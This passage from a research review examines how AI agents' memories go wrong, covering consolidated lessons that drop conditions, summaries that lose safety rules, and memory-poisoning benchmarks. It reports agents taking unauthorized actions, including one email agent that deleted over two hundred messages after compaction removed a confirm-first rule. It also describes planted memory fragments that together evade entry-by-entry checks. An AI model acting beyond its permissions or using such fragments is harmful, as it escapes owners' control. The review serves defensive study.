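Gemma behaved most like people, with repetition raising its truth ratings more than any other model's. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every measure, and its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, which suggests a general preference for familiar statements. Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but less appealing. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, and it rated repeated statements a little less interesting.

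So whether repetition sways a language model depends on the model, and a memory store that is safe with one model may not be safe with another. The rest of the feed also mattered, since differences between feeds accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as differences between the statements. The effect of a repeated description may therefore depend on what else is retrieved with it.

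Bouleimen and colleagues point out that the result for GPT-5-nano seems to conflict with GPT-5's large shifts in debate. This may be because the models differ in size, or because a debate brings new arguments in every round, whereas the feeds repeated one statement word for word. Memory entries with a shared framing fall between these two cases, since each entry describes a different event in similar terms. None of these experiments tests different events described in similar terms with a more capable model.

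The study only compares statements that appeared five times with statements that never appeared, so a single appearance might have had the same effect. The researchers could easily have checked this by asking the models to rate statements they had seen exactly once, which every feed already contained, but they didn't.

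## Lessons distilled from many past sessions

When a framing works by repetition, several entries have to appear in the model's input together. Consolidation removes that requirement because it combines the entries before the agent retrieves anything.

Suppose the kitchen shop's agent condenses its memory every night, and its six notes become one lesson: "Settle refund requests in the first reply. Late returns are normally approved." Retrieving that one entry could be enough for the agent to refund the blender. A reviewer can now read the conclusion directly, which helps because no single note contained it. But the memory no longer mentions the courier, the hospital or the supervisor, so the reviewer can't see why the conclusion is wrong.

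### One pass or many updates

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether consolidation itself does damage. The researchers gave a model good records and varied only how it condensed them. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and writes a program that applies it. GPT-5.4 had already solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers supplied correct solutions to all 19, so mistakes in the records couldn't explain a bad lesson.

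GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 19 puzzles when it had condensed all the solutions into lessons in a single pass. When it instead went through the set repeatedly and updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round, even though the lessons came from these same puzzles.

The fall from 100% to 53% exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once won't necessarily solve it every time. When they repeated the experiment ten times, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% with single-pass lessons and 55.8% with updated ones. The gap is 14 percentage points instead of 42, but it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

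A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them on an average run without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. By then, it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs. Without memory it had solved each of the 33 at least half the time, and a puzzle with even odds has only about a one in a thousand chance of ten straight failures, so the lessons had made some puzzles almost impossible for it to solve.

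Newer models show a similar rise and fall. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control of their memory inside a coding agent, including the ability to revise and delete entries. The table shows the share of 50 test puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
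| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

GPT-5.5 fell by only six puzzles from its peak, which may be noise, since picking the best of several noisy measurements guarantees some apparent decline afterwards. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell by 11 puzzles, which is harder to dismiss as noise. Sonnet 5 also declined but still did better than with no memory. All four models peaked within the first 128 updates, so a developer who tested the memory early and found it helpful would have had no warning of the later decline.

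Length doesn't explain the results. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens cost less than four points.

Zhang and colleagues also compared variants of the update procedure. After 400 updates, GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% of test puzzles when it could rewrite old lessons, and 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them. When it could only add lessons, without access to the earlier ones, it solved 70.0%. With the raw solutions and no lessons, it solved 76.6%, compared with 38.6% with no memory. Editing in place therefore seems especially harmful, and deletion fairly safe. Hiding the earlier lessons helped only when the model updated after every puzzle. With batches of eight, it slightly hurt performance, perhaps because the model needed the earlier lessons to place new material.

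The good result for raw solutions fits Liang and colleagues' finding that transcripts of ten test repairs harmed most models much less than one note condensed from such repairs. But an agent can't keep every record forever, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it will eventually need to condense them.

### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow input

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three causes, one of which is wrong grouping. The puzzles came in six known types, and a model that could keep raw solutions eventually collected solutions to all six, though this took 568 examples. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged puzzles of different types into one lesson. The model could apparently tell the types apart, but not reliably while it was also summarizing them.

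A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, one stored lesson was that changing a substance's state may require a source of heat, such as a lighter or an oven. That is true of melting and boiling but useless for freezing. Another memory store from the same simulation contained a better version, which recommended a lighter or an oven when the stove is broken. The first lesson left out that condition and so presented a workaround as general advice.

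Over a sequence of 15 tasks, a memory store that combined lessons from every task so far accumulated overgeneralized entries about five times as fast as stores built separately for each task. A model classified the entries as overgeneralized or not, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The third cause is narrow input. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the agent puzzles from one family, it kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described the examples it had seen instead of the method behind them. The agents that repaired ten outdated tests in a row had a similarly narrow history, with no case where the test was right.

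All three causes could produce the kitchen shop's overnight lesson. The agent groups a courier's mistake with a customer's illness because both involve late returns. It drops the supervisor's approval, which was the condition for both refunds. Its input is also narrow because it never recorded the ordinary refusals.

Reading the lessons one by one may not reveal the decline. Zhang and colleagues print three versions of a store that GPT-5.4-mini built in ScienceWorld over 20 rounds. The average test score fell from 7.45 with the first version to −8.66 with the last. Yet most of the last version's 17 lessons are sensible, such as reading the recipe before gathering the ingredients, or measuring a temperature before choosing a box. Nobody tested these lessons separately, so it is unclear whether they interfered with one another or whether one or two bad ones caused most of the drop.

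Removing a single lesson from memory improved two models' performance on WebShop, a simulated online store. The memory held eight procedures condensed from 128 successful shopping trips. One advised the agent to go to the next page if the first results contained no plausible match, which seems sensible but sets no limit on how many pages to turn. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini's successes rose from 7 to 14 out of 50 and GPT-5-mini's from 18 to 23, and both turned pages less than half as often. These are single runs, and the researchers removed only this procedure, so the other seven may also have contributed to the failures.

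### Lessons that repeat a wrong diagnosis

Those lessons all came from records of successes. Agents also write lessons after failures, which requires them to work out what went wrong. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs from Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a reflection on the failure and reads it before trying again. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation.

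Of the 50 tasks that took more than one attempt, 16 had what the researchers call frozen memory, meaning at least half of the later reflections nearly duplicated earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks named the object the task was about. In one case the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

A result of exactly zero is somewhat suspicious. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each task's file, so matching some logs to the wrong files would produce the same result. They also report that the agents needed 7.6 attempts on average to solve these tasks, and it is odd that an agent that wrote only about a tomato would eventually deliver the mug.

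They then reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory took one each without it. The agent failed the other 14 within ten attempts, so memory wasn't the only obstacle in those tasks. Two tasks are weak evidence that memory did harm, and a mismatch between logs and files could affect this comparison too.

The newer GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 reflections, but it still repeated itself and solved only two of the tasks. Forgetting the task may therefore be a weakness of older models. Repeating an unhelpful diagnosis seems more persistent, and Dixit and colleagues attribute it to feedback that shows only whether the attempt succeeded. When a program extracted the failed actions from the log and gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo, the average share of near-duplicate reflections fell from 64% to 10%, but the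 agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks.

Repeated false lessons could be redundant, since removing one of 14 reflections about a tomato leaves 13. But reviewing entries one at a time would work well here, because anyone who compared a single reflection with the task would see the mistake.

### From competence to permissions

The experiments so far in this section measure competence. An agent that picks up a lighter when it should freeze something has become worse at its job, but it hasn't started to prioritize finishing over checking. The same causes could easily affect priorities too, because "only with a supervisor's approval" is a condition just like "when the stove is broken". The direction of the effect is less certain, since a faulty lesson could as easily make an agent too cautious as too bold.

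In the most closely related work, Cerruti and colleagues tested both records of permissions that a model updated as messages arrived and records that it wrote in a single pass over the whole history. The table shows how often the model acting on the record took unauthorized and authorized actions.

| Record | Unauthorized actions taken | Authorized actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, one pass | 1.3% | 97.4% |
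| Free text, updated | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured fields, one pass | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured fields, updated | 27.7% | 94.5% |

Updating the record greatly increased unauthorized actions, while authorized ones fell only slightly. The agents mostly erred by acting when they shouldn't have, so this isn't a general loss of ability like the one on the puzzles.

Rebuilding the structured record from the full history after every three blocks cut the unauthorized rate from 27.7% to 4.3%, but the benefit depended heavily on timing. In a smaller purchasing test, the rate was 2.5% if the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% if two ordinary updates followed it. Slow accumulation of errors can't explain such a quick rise. Showing the model similar earlier messages during each update didn't help, which suggests that it misread the new messages.

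Consolidation can also delete a restriction. Long-running agents often use compaction, which replaces most of the history in the model's input with a summary so that work can continue. Cerruti and colleagues report that in February 2026, compaction removed an owner's instruction telling an email agent to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

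*Governance Decay* (2026) reports the same failure in seven model families. Agents reliably refused a prohibited action while the rule was in their input, but carried it out once the summary had dropped the rule. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that summarizers condensed unlabeled safety rules at the same rate as the surrounding text. Automatically finding rules and restoring them after summarization closed only about half the gap, because many rules are plain statements without words like "must" or "never".

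*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a test in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, whereas extracting the constraints separately preserved most of them. It suggests that these losses come from rewriting rather than shortening, because replacing old material with placeholders worked as well as summarizing it. But that comparison measured how many software problems were solved, not how many constraints survived, so it is weak evidence for this explanation.

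An agent's memory may also keep a claim but lose its source. Zhan and colleagues combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models and gave them claims that the user had never endorsed, such as a suggestion from the assistant. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some of these claims gained authority by being recorded as facts about the user, decisions or standing rules. The other combination kept none of them. On average, 74.0% of the claims were forgotten, 17.8% gained authority and 8.2% kept their proper status, so about two in three of the remembered claims gained authority. When the researchers required the model to keep the claims, 55.8% gained authority. Telling it to record who had said each one, and whether anyone had endorsed it, reduced this to 9.9%.

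Invented rules can also discourage action. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves during long tasks. The models invented restrictions more often (in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries) than approvals (0.1% and 1.3%).

The approvals seem to have had more effect. Chu reran the tasks with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. Without the false approvals, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu hadn't planned this comparison. In the planned test, removing the false restrictions reduced requests for confirmation only from 126 to 119 in 148 runs, which could well be chance. Many of the invented restrictions came from one vague line in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a line that explained where requirements come from cut invented restrictions on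 new tasks from 1.8% to 0.3%.

### True facts combined into an unsupported note

A note can be wrong even if every fact in it comes from the history. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, looked for such notes among 400 that models had written about long conversations. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy. Elsewhere, the history describes her friends and contacts as supportive. The note says that she is actively building the academy and that her network supports this effort, but neither claim appears in the history.

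In another case, Tim is learning the violin and has been playing the piano again for about four months, but the note records that he has been learning the violin for that long. The note passed a check against the passages it cited, and the error was found only when the check included more of the history.

The shop's agent could make the same kind of mistake. From "supervisor approved" and "settle routine matters in the conversation", it might write to memory that supervisors regard late refunds as routine. In the hospital and discount-code example, the agent drew that inference while handling a request. Here the inference would be saved as a fact that every later session could retrieve.

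Liu and Zhao first checked the notes against their cited passages, which were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51.0% in the other. About 60% of these notes were valid when the check included more of the earlier conversation, so their contents were right despite the incomplete citations. Between 17% and 21% of all notes remained unsupported. Models supplied most of these labels, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. The search that selected the extra passages may have missed support for a few notes.

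The researchers then asked three models to decide which notes to admit to memory. The table gives the share of the 78 unsupported notes that each model admitted.

| Checking model | Cited passages only | With more history | With more history and a list of claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The models admitted 59% of unsupported notes in the best result and nearly 90% in the worst. With its best setting, Qwen admitted 90.7% of valid notes and 76.9% of unsupported ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a note is true. More history helped all three models keep valid notes with incomplete citations, but it also led Gemma and Llama to admit more unsupported notes.

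A controlled test by Liu and Zhao helps explain why. They built 70 sets of examples in which the relevant facts appeared either together or in separate parts of a conversation. When the facts were scattered, Qwen detected only 8.6% of the invalid notes when judging each note as a whole, and 11.4% when it also had a list of the claims to check.

Qwen usually noticed when the researchers removed the evidence that a valid note needed, so it wasn't simply overlooking distant passages. When they kept the invalid notes but replaced the related facts with irrelevant text of the same length, Qwen's acceptance rate for whole notes fell from 88.4% to 10.1%. Several true and relevant facts had made the false connection between them look credible, and the checker is prone to the same mistake as the model that wrote the note.

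Asking a model to check more statements can make it reject valid notes. Liu and Zhao kept valid notes unchanged but asked the models to verify four additional statements, all of them true. Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed, from 99.4% to 98.1%. A developer who responds to bad notes by lengthening the checklist could end up with a checker that rejects nearly every note.

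### Two formal limits on checkers

Liu and Zhao also prove two results about checkers. Both proofs are short, and both apply to fewer checkers than one might expect.

Proposition 1 concerns notes that need more than one piece of evidence. Let $m$ be a note that follows from the passages $e_i$ and $e_j$ together but from neither alone. For example, one session gives a delivery date, another gives the date of a refund, and the note says that the refund came 41 days after delivery. Suppose a checker gives each passage its own score $V(m, e_k)$ for how well it supports the note, and accepts the note only if the best score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

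$$\max_k V(m, e_k) > \tau$$

A checker that scores passages one at a time and relies on the highest score will reject a valid note if every passage scores below $\tau$. The note can be accepted if the checker reads the two passages together.

Lemma 1 concerns what a checker sees of the note. Some checkers first convert a note into a simpler form $\phi(m)$, such as a list of the things it mentions. Take the notes "She moved to Boston after starting the new job" and "She moved to Boston because of the new job", and suppose the history $E$ supports the first but not the second. Call them $m^+$ and $m^-$. If the simpler form lists only the move and the job, it is the same for both notes. A checker that works only from this form and the evidence computes its score as $V(m, E) = g(\phi(m), E)$, and therefore

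$$\phi(m^+) = \phi(m^-) \quad \Rightarrow \quad V(m^+, E) = V(m^-, E)$$

The checker has to accept both notes or reject both, however capable its model is. The lemma doesn't apply to a checker that sees the original note or a simplified version that keeps "after" and "because".

The experiments roughly match the lemma. When the checkers judged each claim in a note separately, Qwen detected 16.5% of unsupported connections, and Gemma and Llama detected none. When they judged whole notes, Qwen detected 60.8%, Gemma 93.7% and Llama 59.5%. Qwen's 16.5% may come from claims that still contained part of the connection.

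Neither result rules out a checker that reads the whole note alongside all the evidence, even if it returns only a single score. Qwen's 8.6% shows that such a checker can still fail, but one model's result doesn't prove that every such checker must. Both results also concern whether a single note follows from its history. Each of the kitchen shop's six notes does, so even a perfect checker of this kind would admit all six.

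## Measuring harm that is spread across several entries

When every note is supported by the history it was written from, checking notes against their sources can't reveal a joint effect. A developer has to test how the notes change the agent's behavior, and whether they do so separately or only together. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defined measures for this and applied them to ten models. Its benchmark covers entries planted by attackers, while Zhao and colleagues studied notes that accumulate during ordinary work, but the measures apply to both.

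### One entry, several entries or a later context

The benchmark has 1,227 cases. Each combines correct background entries, planted entries and a later request that has a correct answer and an answer the attacker wants. The cases come in three levels:

- **Single-entry cases (353):** one entry contains all the harm, such as a false address for a company's server.
- **Spread-out cases (253):** several entries each look plausible, and the harm appears only when the agent reads them together.
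- **Delayed cases (621):** one entry does nothing until a particular kind of request comes up, such as a monthly report.

The agent retrieves three entries per request. A program labels an answer corrupted if its wording matches the attacker's answer well, and clearly better than it matches the correct answer. Without a defense, the agents gave corrupted answers in 45.4% of single-entry cases, 51.7% of spread-out cases and 76.7% of delayed cases. In the spread-out cases, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 43%, and GPT-5 the highest, 60%.

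These rates are probably a little high. In a comparison with human labels, the program flagged all 193 corrupted answers, but it also flagged 63 that people considered ambiguous.

Cases where harm is spread across several entries depend heavily on retrieval, because the agent needs all the fragments at once. A larger store can therefore weaken the effect. When GPT-5 used Mem0, a widely used memory system, and searched it by meaning, corruption in these cases fell from 38% with 50 background records to 8% with 500. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the opposite trend in office assistants, whose violations rose as memory grew. The two results are compatible because unrelated records can displace planted fragments from the input, whereas the office assistants' violations came from the accumulated records themselves.

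### How the defenses fare

Gao and colleagues tested a dozen defenses. The table gives the share of corrupted answers with five of them.

| Defense | Single-entry | Spread-out | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Model judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Novelty filter | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
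| Combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check compares each new entry with trusted memory and rejects any that appear to overwrite it. The model judge, a small Qwen3 model, decides whether an entry is safe and useful to store. The novelty filter rejects entries that look too different from what the memory already contains. Source reliability admits every entry but ranks entries from less trusted sources lower at retrieval. The combined defense uses all of these except the judge.

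The consistency check removed about nine-tenths of the corruption in single-entry cases but only a little over half in cases where the harm was spread across several entries. Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made when an entry is written have a structural blind spot. That conclusion is fair, but in the same results, checks that judge one entry at a time still stopped many of the spread-out cases.

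Some of this success arises because an attack that needs all its fragments fails if a check catches any one of them. If a check catches each fragment a quarter of the time, independently of the others, it will break up 58% of attacks that need three fragments, since $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58$. Source reliability probably benefits in the same way, because pushing one fragment out of the top three is enough to stop the attack. Source reliability barely helps in single-entry or delayed cases.

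If the effect is instead redundant, so that any one of three entries is enough to cause the harm, the same check has to catch all three to prevent it, which it will do less than 2% of the time.

The checks also had more information than a strict entry-by-entry review would. The consistency check compared each entry with trusted memories, and the judge received a summary of the store. But neither had access to fragments that arrived later or to the request that would combine them.

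It's harder to measure how much the defenses impair normal performance. The researchers set the adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of harmless entries in a separate sample, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed close to 94% with all five defenses. But the consistency check and novelty filter admit the background entries automatically, and the clean test contains no other new information, so the test could hardly show any harm from these two filters. In a supplementary test where the agent needed new information, a control that rejected every new entry reduced corruption to 3.7% and accuracy to 2.2%.

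### Are the fragments really harmless?

The checks may also work because some fragments are suspicious by themselves. In the paper's example of harm spread across entries, one of three notes about a company's software environments contains the attacker's web address. A careful reviewer could question that note without seeing the other two.

Human reviewers required the planted content to look benign on the surface, which is a weaker condition than being harmless. Of 2,575 candidate cases, they rejected 1,007 and marked another 726 for major revision. Most of the revisions concerned cases spread across several entries, often because the fragments together failed to produce the intended effect. It seems hard to write fragments that are natural alone and reliably harmful together. Still, *MemIncept*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found coordinated, ordinary-looking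 entries more effective than single ones.

The novelty filter adds up to 0.55 points for unfamiliar words, up to 0.25 for unfamiliar items such as web or email addresses, and up to 0.20 for suspicious signs of an outside source, then rejects any entry that scores above 0.68. Unfamiliar words alone can't reach that threshold, so every entry it rejected contained a new address or similar item, or a sign of an outside source. The filter cut corruption in spread-out cases by more than half, so many of those cases must include a fragment with one of these features. A reviewer can examine a new address, though it isn't proof of bad intent.

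The kitchen shop's six notes contain no addresses or statements that anything has been replaced, so both filters would admit all six. Source reliability wouldn't change their relative order, because the same agent wrote them all. The combined defense has the best results in the table, but it would leave the shop's memory unchanged.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the shop's. In one condition, the agent's past experiences were authentic, and the researchers changed only which ones it kept. A misleading selection made DeepSeek-V4-Flash switch to the worse choice in 68.9% of the cases where it had chosen correctly both without memory and with an unmanipulated memory. A model judge reduced this only to 68.2%.

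The agent made the right choice 96.2% of the time when it could learn from the whole pool of records, but 28.8% of the time when it had only the misleading selection, which left some out. The shop's memory similarly leaves out the ordinary refusals.

The two benchmarks are only roughly comparable because they use different models and judges. Pan and colleagues also chose misleading selections on purpose and had the agent turn its experiences into a general policy before acting, so the harm may end up in a single lesson. Even so, the contrast suggests that the judge's success in MemPoison depends partly on visible faults in the fragments, and that a judge would do worse on entries without them.

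### Single influence and pairwise interaction

To measure what entries contribute, Gao and colleagues ran removal tests on the retrieved set. Let $r$ be the agent's answer with all the retrieved entries, and $r_{-i}$ its answer when entry $i$ is missing and everything else stays the same. Let $s$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the wording matches the harmful answer. The influence of a single entry is

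$$\Delta_i = s(r) - s(r_{-i})$$

A large positive value means that the answer moves away from the harmful one when the entry is missing. For two entries, the researchers also remove both at once, which gives the answer $r_{-ij}$ and a joint-removal effect of

$$D_{ij} = s(r) - s(r_{-ij})$$

The pairwise interaction compares the two single removals with the joint one:

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - D_{ij}$$

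If two entries contribute independently, the effects of removing each one alone add up to the effect of removing both, and the interaction is zero. The interaction is positive when the single effects add up to more than the joint effect. This happens when the harm needs both entries, because removing either one then has the same effect as removing both. If either entry can produce the harm without the other, the single effects add up to less than the joint effect and the interaction is negative.

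Writing out the terms gives

$$\Omega_{ij} = s(r) - s(r_{-i}) - s(r_{-j}) + s(r_{-ij})$$

This has the same form as the standard pairwise difference in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on measuring how inputs contribute to a model's output. There, too, a positive value means two inputs complement each other, and a negative value means they are redundant.

In the spread-out cases, removing the fragments together lowered the match score by an average of 0.478, and the average interaction was 0.176. Removal also corrected 88.9% of the corrupted answers. The result held when the researchers deleted the fragments from the store and let the agent search again, so that other entries could take their place; 90.5% of the corrupted answers became correct.

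These averages cover only cases where all the fragments entered the memory and the agent retrieved them together. With defenses applied when entries were written to memory, in 38.6% of spread-out cases the fragments got into memory but the agent didn't retrieve all of them. When it did retrieve them all, 83.6% of cases caused harm. Harm here includes any case where removing the fragments lowered the match score, even slightly, so 83.6% is not the share of corrupted answers.

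If both averages cover the same pairs, the two single influences add up to $0.478 + 0.176 = 0.654$, which gives a rough estimate of 0.33 for each fragment. Removing one fragment therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of removing both. An ordinary test that removes one entry at a time would detect most fragments like these, so they are fairly easy to trace after the agent has acted on them, even though they are hard to recognize when they enter the memory.

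### Three cases worked by hand

Removal tests don't always work so well. The following three cases are invented, not results from the benchmark. In each, the score is 1 if the kitchen shop's agent refunds the blender without checking and 0 if it checks first. With none of the relevant notes, the agent always checks.

**Both notes are needed.** Suppose the agent skips the check only if it reads both the hospital note and the discount-code note. Removing either note lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each has an influence of 1. Removing both also lowers it from 1 to 0. The interaction is $1 + 1 - 1 = +1$.

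**Either note suffices.** Suppose instead that the kettle note and the toaster note can each cause the refund alone. Removing only one doesn't stop the refund, so both single influences are 0. Removing both does stop it, so their joint influence is 1 and the interaction is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. The pairwise test therefore detects an effect that single removals miss.

**Any three of five notes suffice.** If one or two notes are removed, at least three remain and the agent still gives the refund. All five single influences and all ten joint-removal effects are therefore 0, and every interaction is $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$. Removing any three notes would stop the refund.

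| Case | Remove one | Remove two | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Agent checks | Agent checks | +1 |
| Either suffices | Agent refunds | Agent checks | −1 |
| Any three of five | Agent refunds | Agent refunds | 0 |

In the last case, the pairwise results are the same as for five notes that have no effect. Testing notes alone or in pairs, with the others absent, wouldn't reveal the effect either, because two notes aren't enough to cause the refund.

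More generally, if any $k$ of $n$ notes are enough to produce an effect, a removal test detects it only when it removes at least $n - k + 1$ notes at once. With six notes, the test has to remove three at a time if any four are enough, and all six if any one is enough. A developer who wants to find such effects needs a way to test larger groups of notes.

A positive interaction can come from an additive effect as well as a conjunctive one. Suppose two notes don't combine into any new conclusion, but each pushes the agent halfway to skipping the check. The agent skips it only when it has both notes, so the interaction is again +1. The formula can't distinguish the two kinds of effect, so the measured value of 0.176 could reflect either.

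### Redundancy outside the worked examples

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the "either suffices" pattern in real models, though with documents instead of memory entries. They studied questions about long reports where the same fact appears more than once, for example in a chart and in the text beside it. When a model had answered a question correctly, they hid the official source passage. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after this but were no longer correct once every known copy was hidden. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model.

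Yuan and colleagues point out that hiding one passage tests only whether the answer needs that passage. Hiding every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. In the shop's case, a removal test could show that praise for speed caused the refund, but not whether the kettle note or the toaster note was responsible.

Redundancy can also come from the model itself. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing passages one at a time could show if a claim came from the supplied passages or from the model's training. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One reason is that a model can often produce the same claim from the remaining passages or from what it learned in training. Similarly, an agent already inclined to grant refunds may do so with little influence from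 its notes.

Real agents are also less consistent than those in the worked cases. If an agent refunds the blender in 98% of runs with all five notes and 95% with four, removing one note does have an effect. But an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level would require nearly 600 runs of each version. A shop that repeats the task only a few times would probably see no change.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an existing audit tool, has this weakness. It scores each memory by removing it and replaying the harmful event. Its developers acknowledge that this may work less well when several coordinated memories support the harm, so they add a second score for memories that contradict related ones. Together, the two scores worked very well against planted memories. On question answering with GPT-4o, removing the most suspicious entries cut the attack's success rate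 from 70% to zero. However, the second score wouldn't help much with the shop's notes, because they don't contradict one another.

Work on causation offers a different way to assign responsibility. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. No single vote decided the 11–0 election, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote contributed. They give each voter for the winner some responsibility, though less than in the 6–5 election. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) puts each voter's responsibility in the 11–0 election at 1/6, because five votes have to change before any one vote becomes decisive.

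Counting removed notes in the same way gives each note a responsibility of 1 if both are needed, 1/2 if either suffices, and 1/3 if any three of five suffice. These figures are more sensible than an influence of zero. But a developer can't calculate them without knowing what happens when several notes are missing, which removing one note at a time doesn't show.

Testing pairs therefore catches redundant effects when two entries can replace each other, but misses those with more entries to spare. Planted fragments are easier to detect, since an attack that needs every fragment fails when any one is removed. Notes from ordinary work are more likely to resemble the three-in-five case, because nobody arranged them so that each would be necessary and retrieval tends to bring similar notes together. If the refund still happens after every single and pairwise removal, the shop has learned only that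 the refund doesn't depend on any particular one or two notes.

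## What the cases share, and why checking entries singly misses joint effects

The six groups of experiments don't provide equally strong evidence for joint effects, as the table shows. Office assistants and coding agents have separate rows because their results differ.

| Cases | Attacker | Where entries combine | Number of entries varied | One entry enough | Length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
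| Records of ordinary tasks | No | Reading | Yes, from one to nine | Not tested | For three entries only |
| Growing memory, office assistants | No | Writing or reading | Yes, by size of store | Sometimes | No |
| Growing memory, coding agents | No | Reading | Yes, by amount of text | No | No |
| Justified exceptions | No | Writing | No, only past sessions | Yes | For short profiles only |
| Repeated framings | In some studies | Reading | Yes, by share | Depends on the model | In some studies |
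| Distilled lessons | No | Writing | No, only updates | Sometimes | Yes |
| Harm spread across entries | Yes | Retrieval, then reading | Yes, by removal | No, by design | Roughly |

In most of these cases the harm comes from what the entries leave out. The records of ordinary tasks contain no refusals, the waiver notes don't say what occasioned the waiver, and the distilled lessons omit the conditions under which they apply. A reviewer who checks an entry for faults can miss these omissions because what the entry does say is usually true.

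When a model merges several records into one lesson, it writes a sentence that a reviewer can read and question, such as the severance range or the kitchen shop's overnight lesson. But if the entries first appear together in the model's input, their combination lasts only for that task and leaves no text to review.

To demonstrate a joint effect, a study has to vary the number of entries, keep the amount of text constant and test each entry alone. Dabas and colleagues came closest to this with their memories of impatient users, but only one of two models needed several entries to show the effect. Zhao and colleagues never tested entries alone, and the coding experiment did not keep the amount of text constant.

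### Content or sheer volume

These studies disagree mainly on whether entries do harm through their content or their volume. Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to content, because padding of the same length left their agents' behavior almost unchanged. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute part of the harm to volume, because their coding agents leaked more credentials as unrelated notes accumulated around an unchanged workflow note.

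These results conflict less than they seem to, because the amounts of text are so different. In one of the published household prompts, the agent has to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. It also receives three notes, about 150 words in total, which advise it to keep to the objects the task needs, to find an object before using it, and not to worry about extra steps if the core steps are done. The coding agents had up to 15,000 words of routine notes, roughly a hundred times as much. Length could easily be harmless at 150 words and harmful at 15,000.

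The padding wasn't quite neutral either. GPT-4o lengthened the instructions with clarifications and constraints as well as description. The extra constraints might make an agent more careful and so hide some of the harm caused by length. The household padding also included text encouraging the agent to proceed with its plan, which would have the opposite effect, so the net bias is unclear.

Several other results suggest that the harm comes from the content of the text rather than its volume. Liang and colleagues compared notes with transcripts of the same sessions. In the 153 scenarios that didn't involve a reviewed batch, notes led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to act unsafely 4 to 20 times as often as transcripts did, even though transcripts are generally longer. In the reading experiments by Geng and colleagues, ten sentences were enough to change most of Grok 4's answers.

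Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in the simulated store WebShop. The success rate was 64% with lessons condensed from 8 shopping trips but 20% with lessons condensed from 128, no better than with no memory. Performance with raw records held up as their number grew, even though raw records take up more of the input. These results concern competence rather than caution, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that text does harm merely by being present.

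The evidence for volume as an explanation comes mostly from the coding agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, showed the steepest rise in leaks, and Opus 4.6 showed the smallest rise. That fits dilution, since a weaker model may lose track of its safety instructions sooner in a long input. It also fits Al-Tawaha and colleagues' explanation that Haiku reasons less well about safety.

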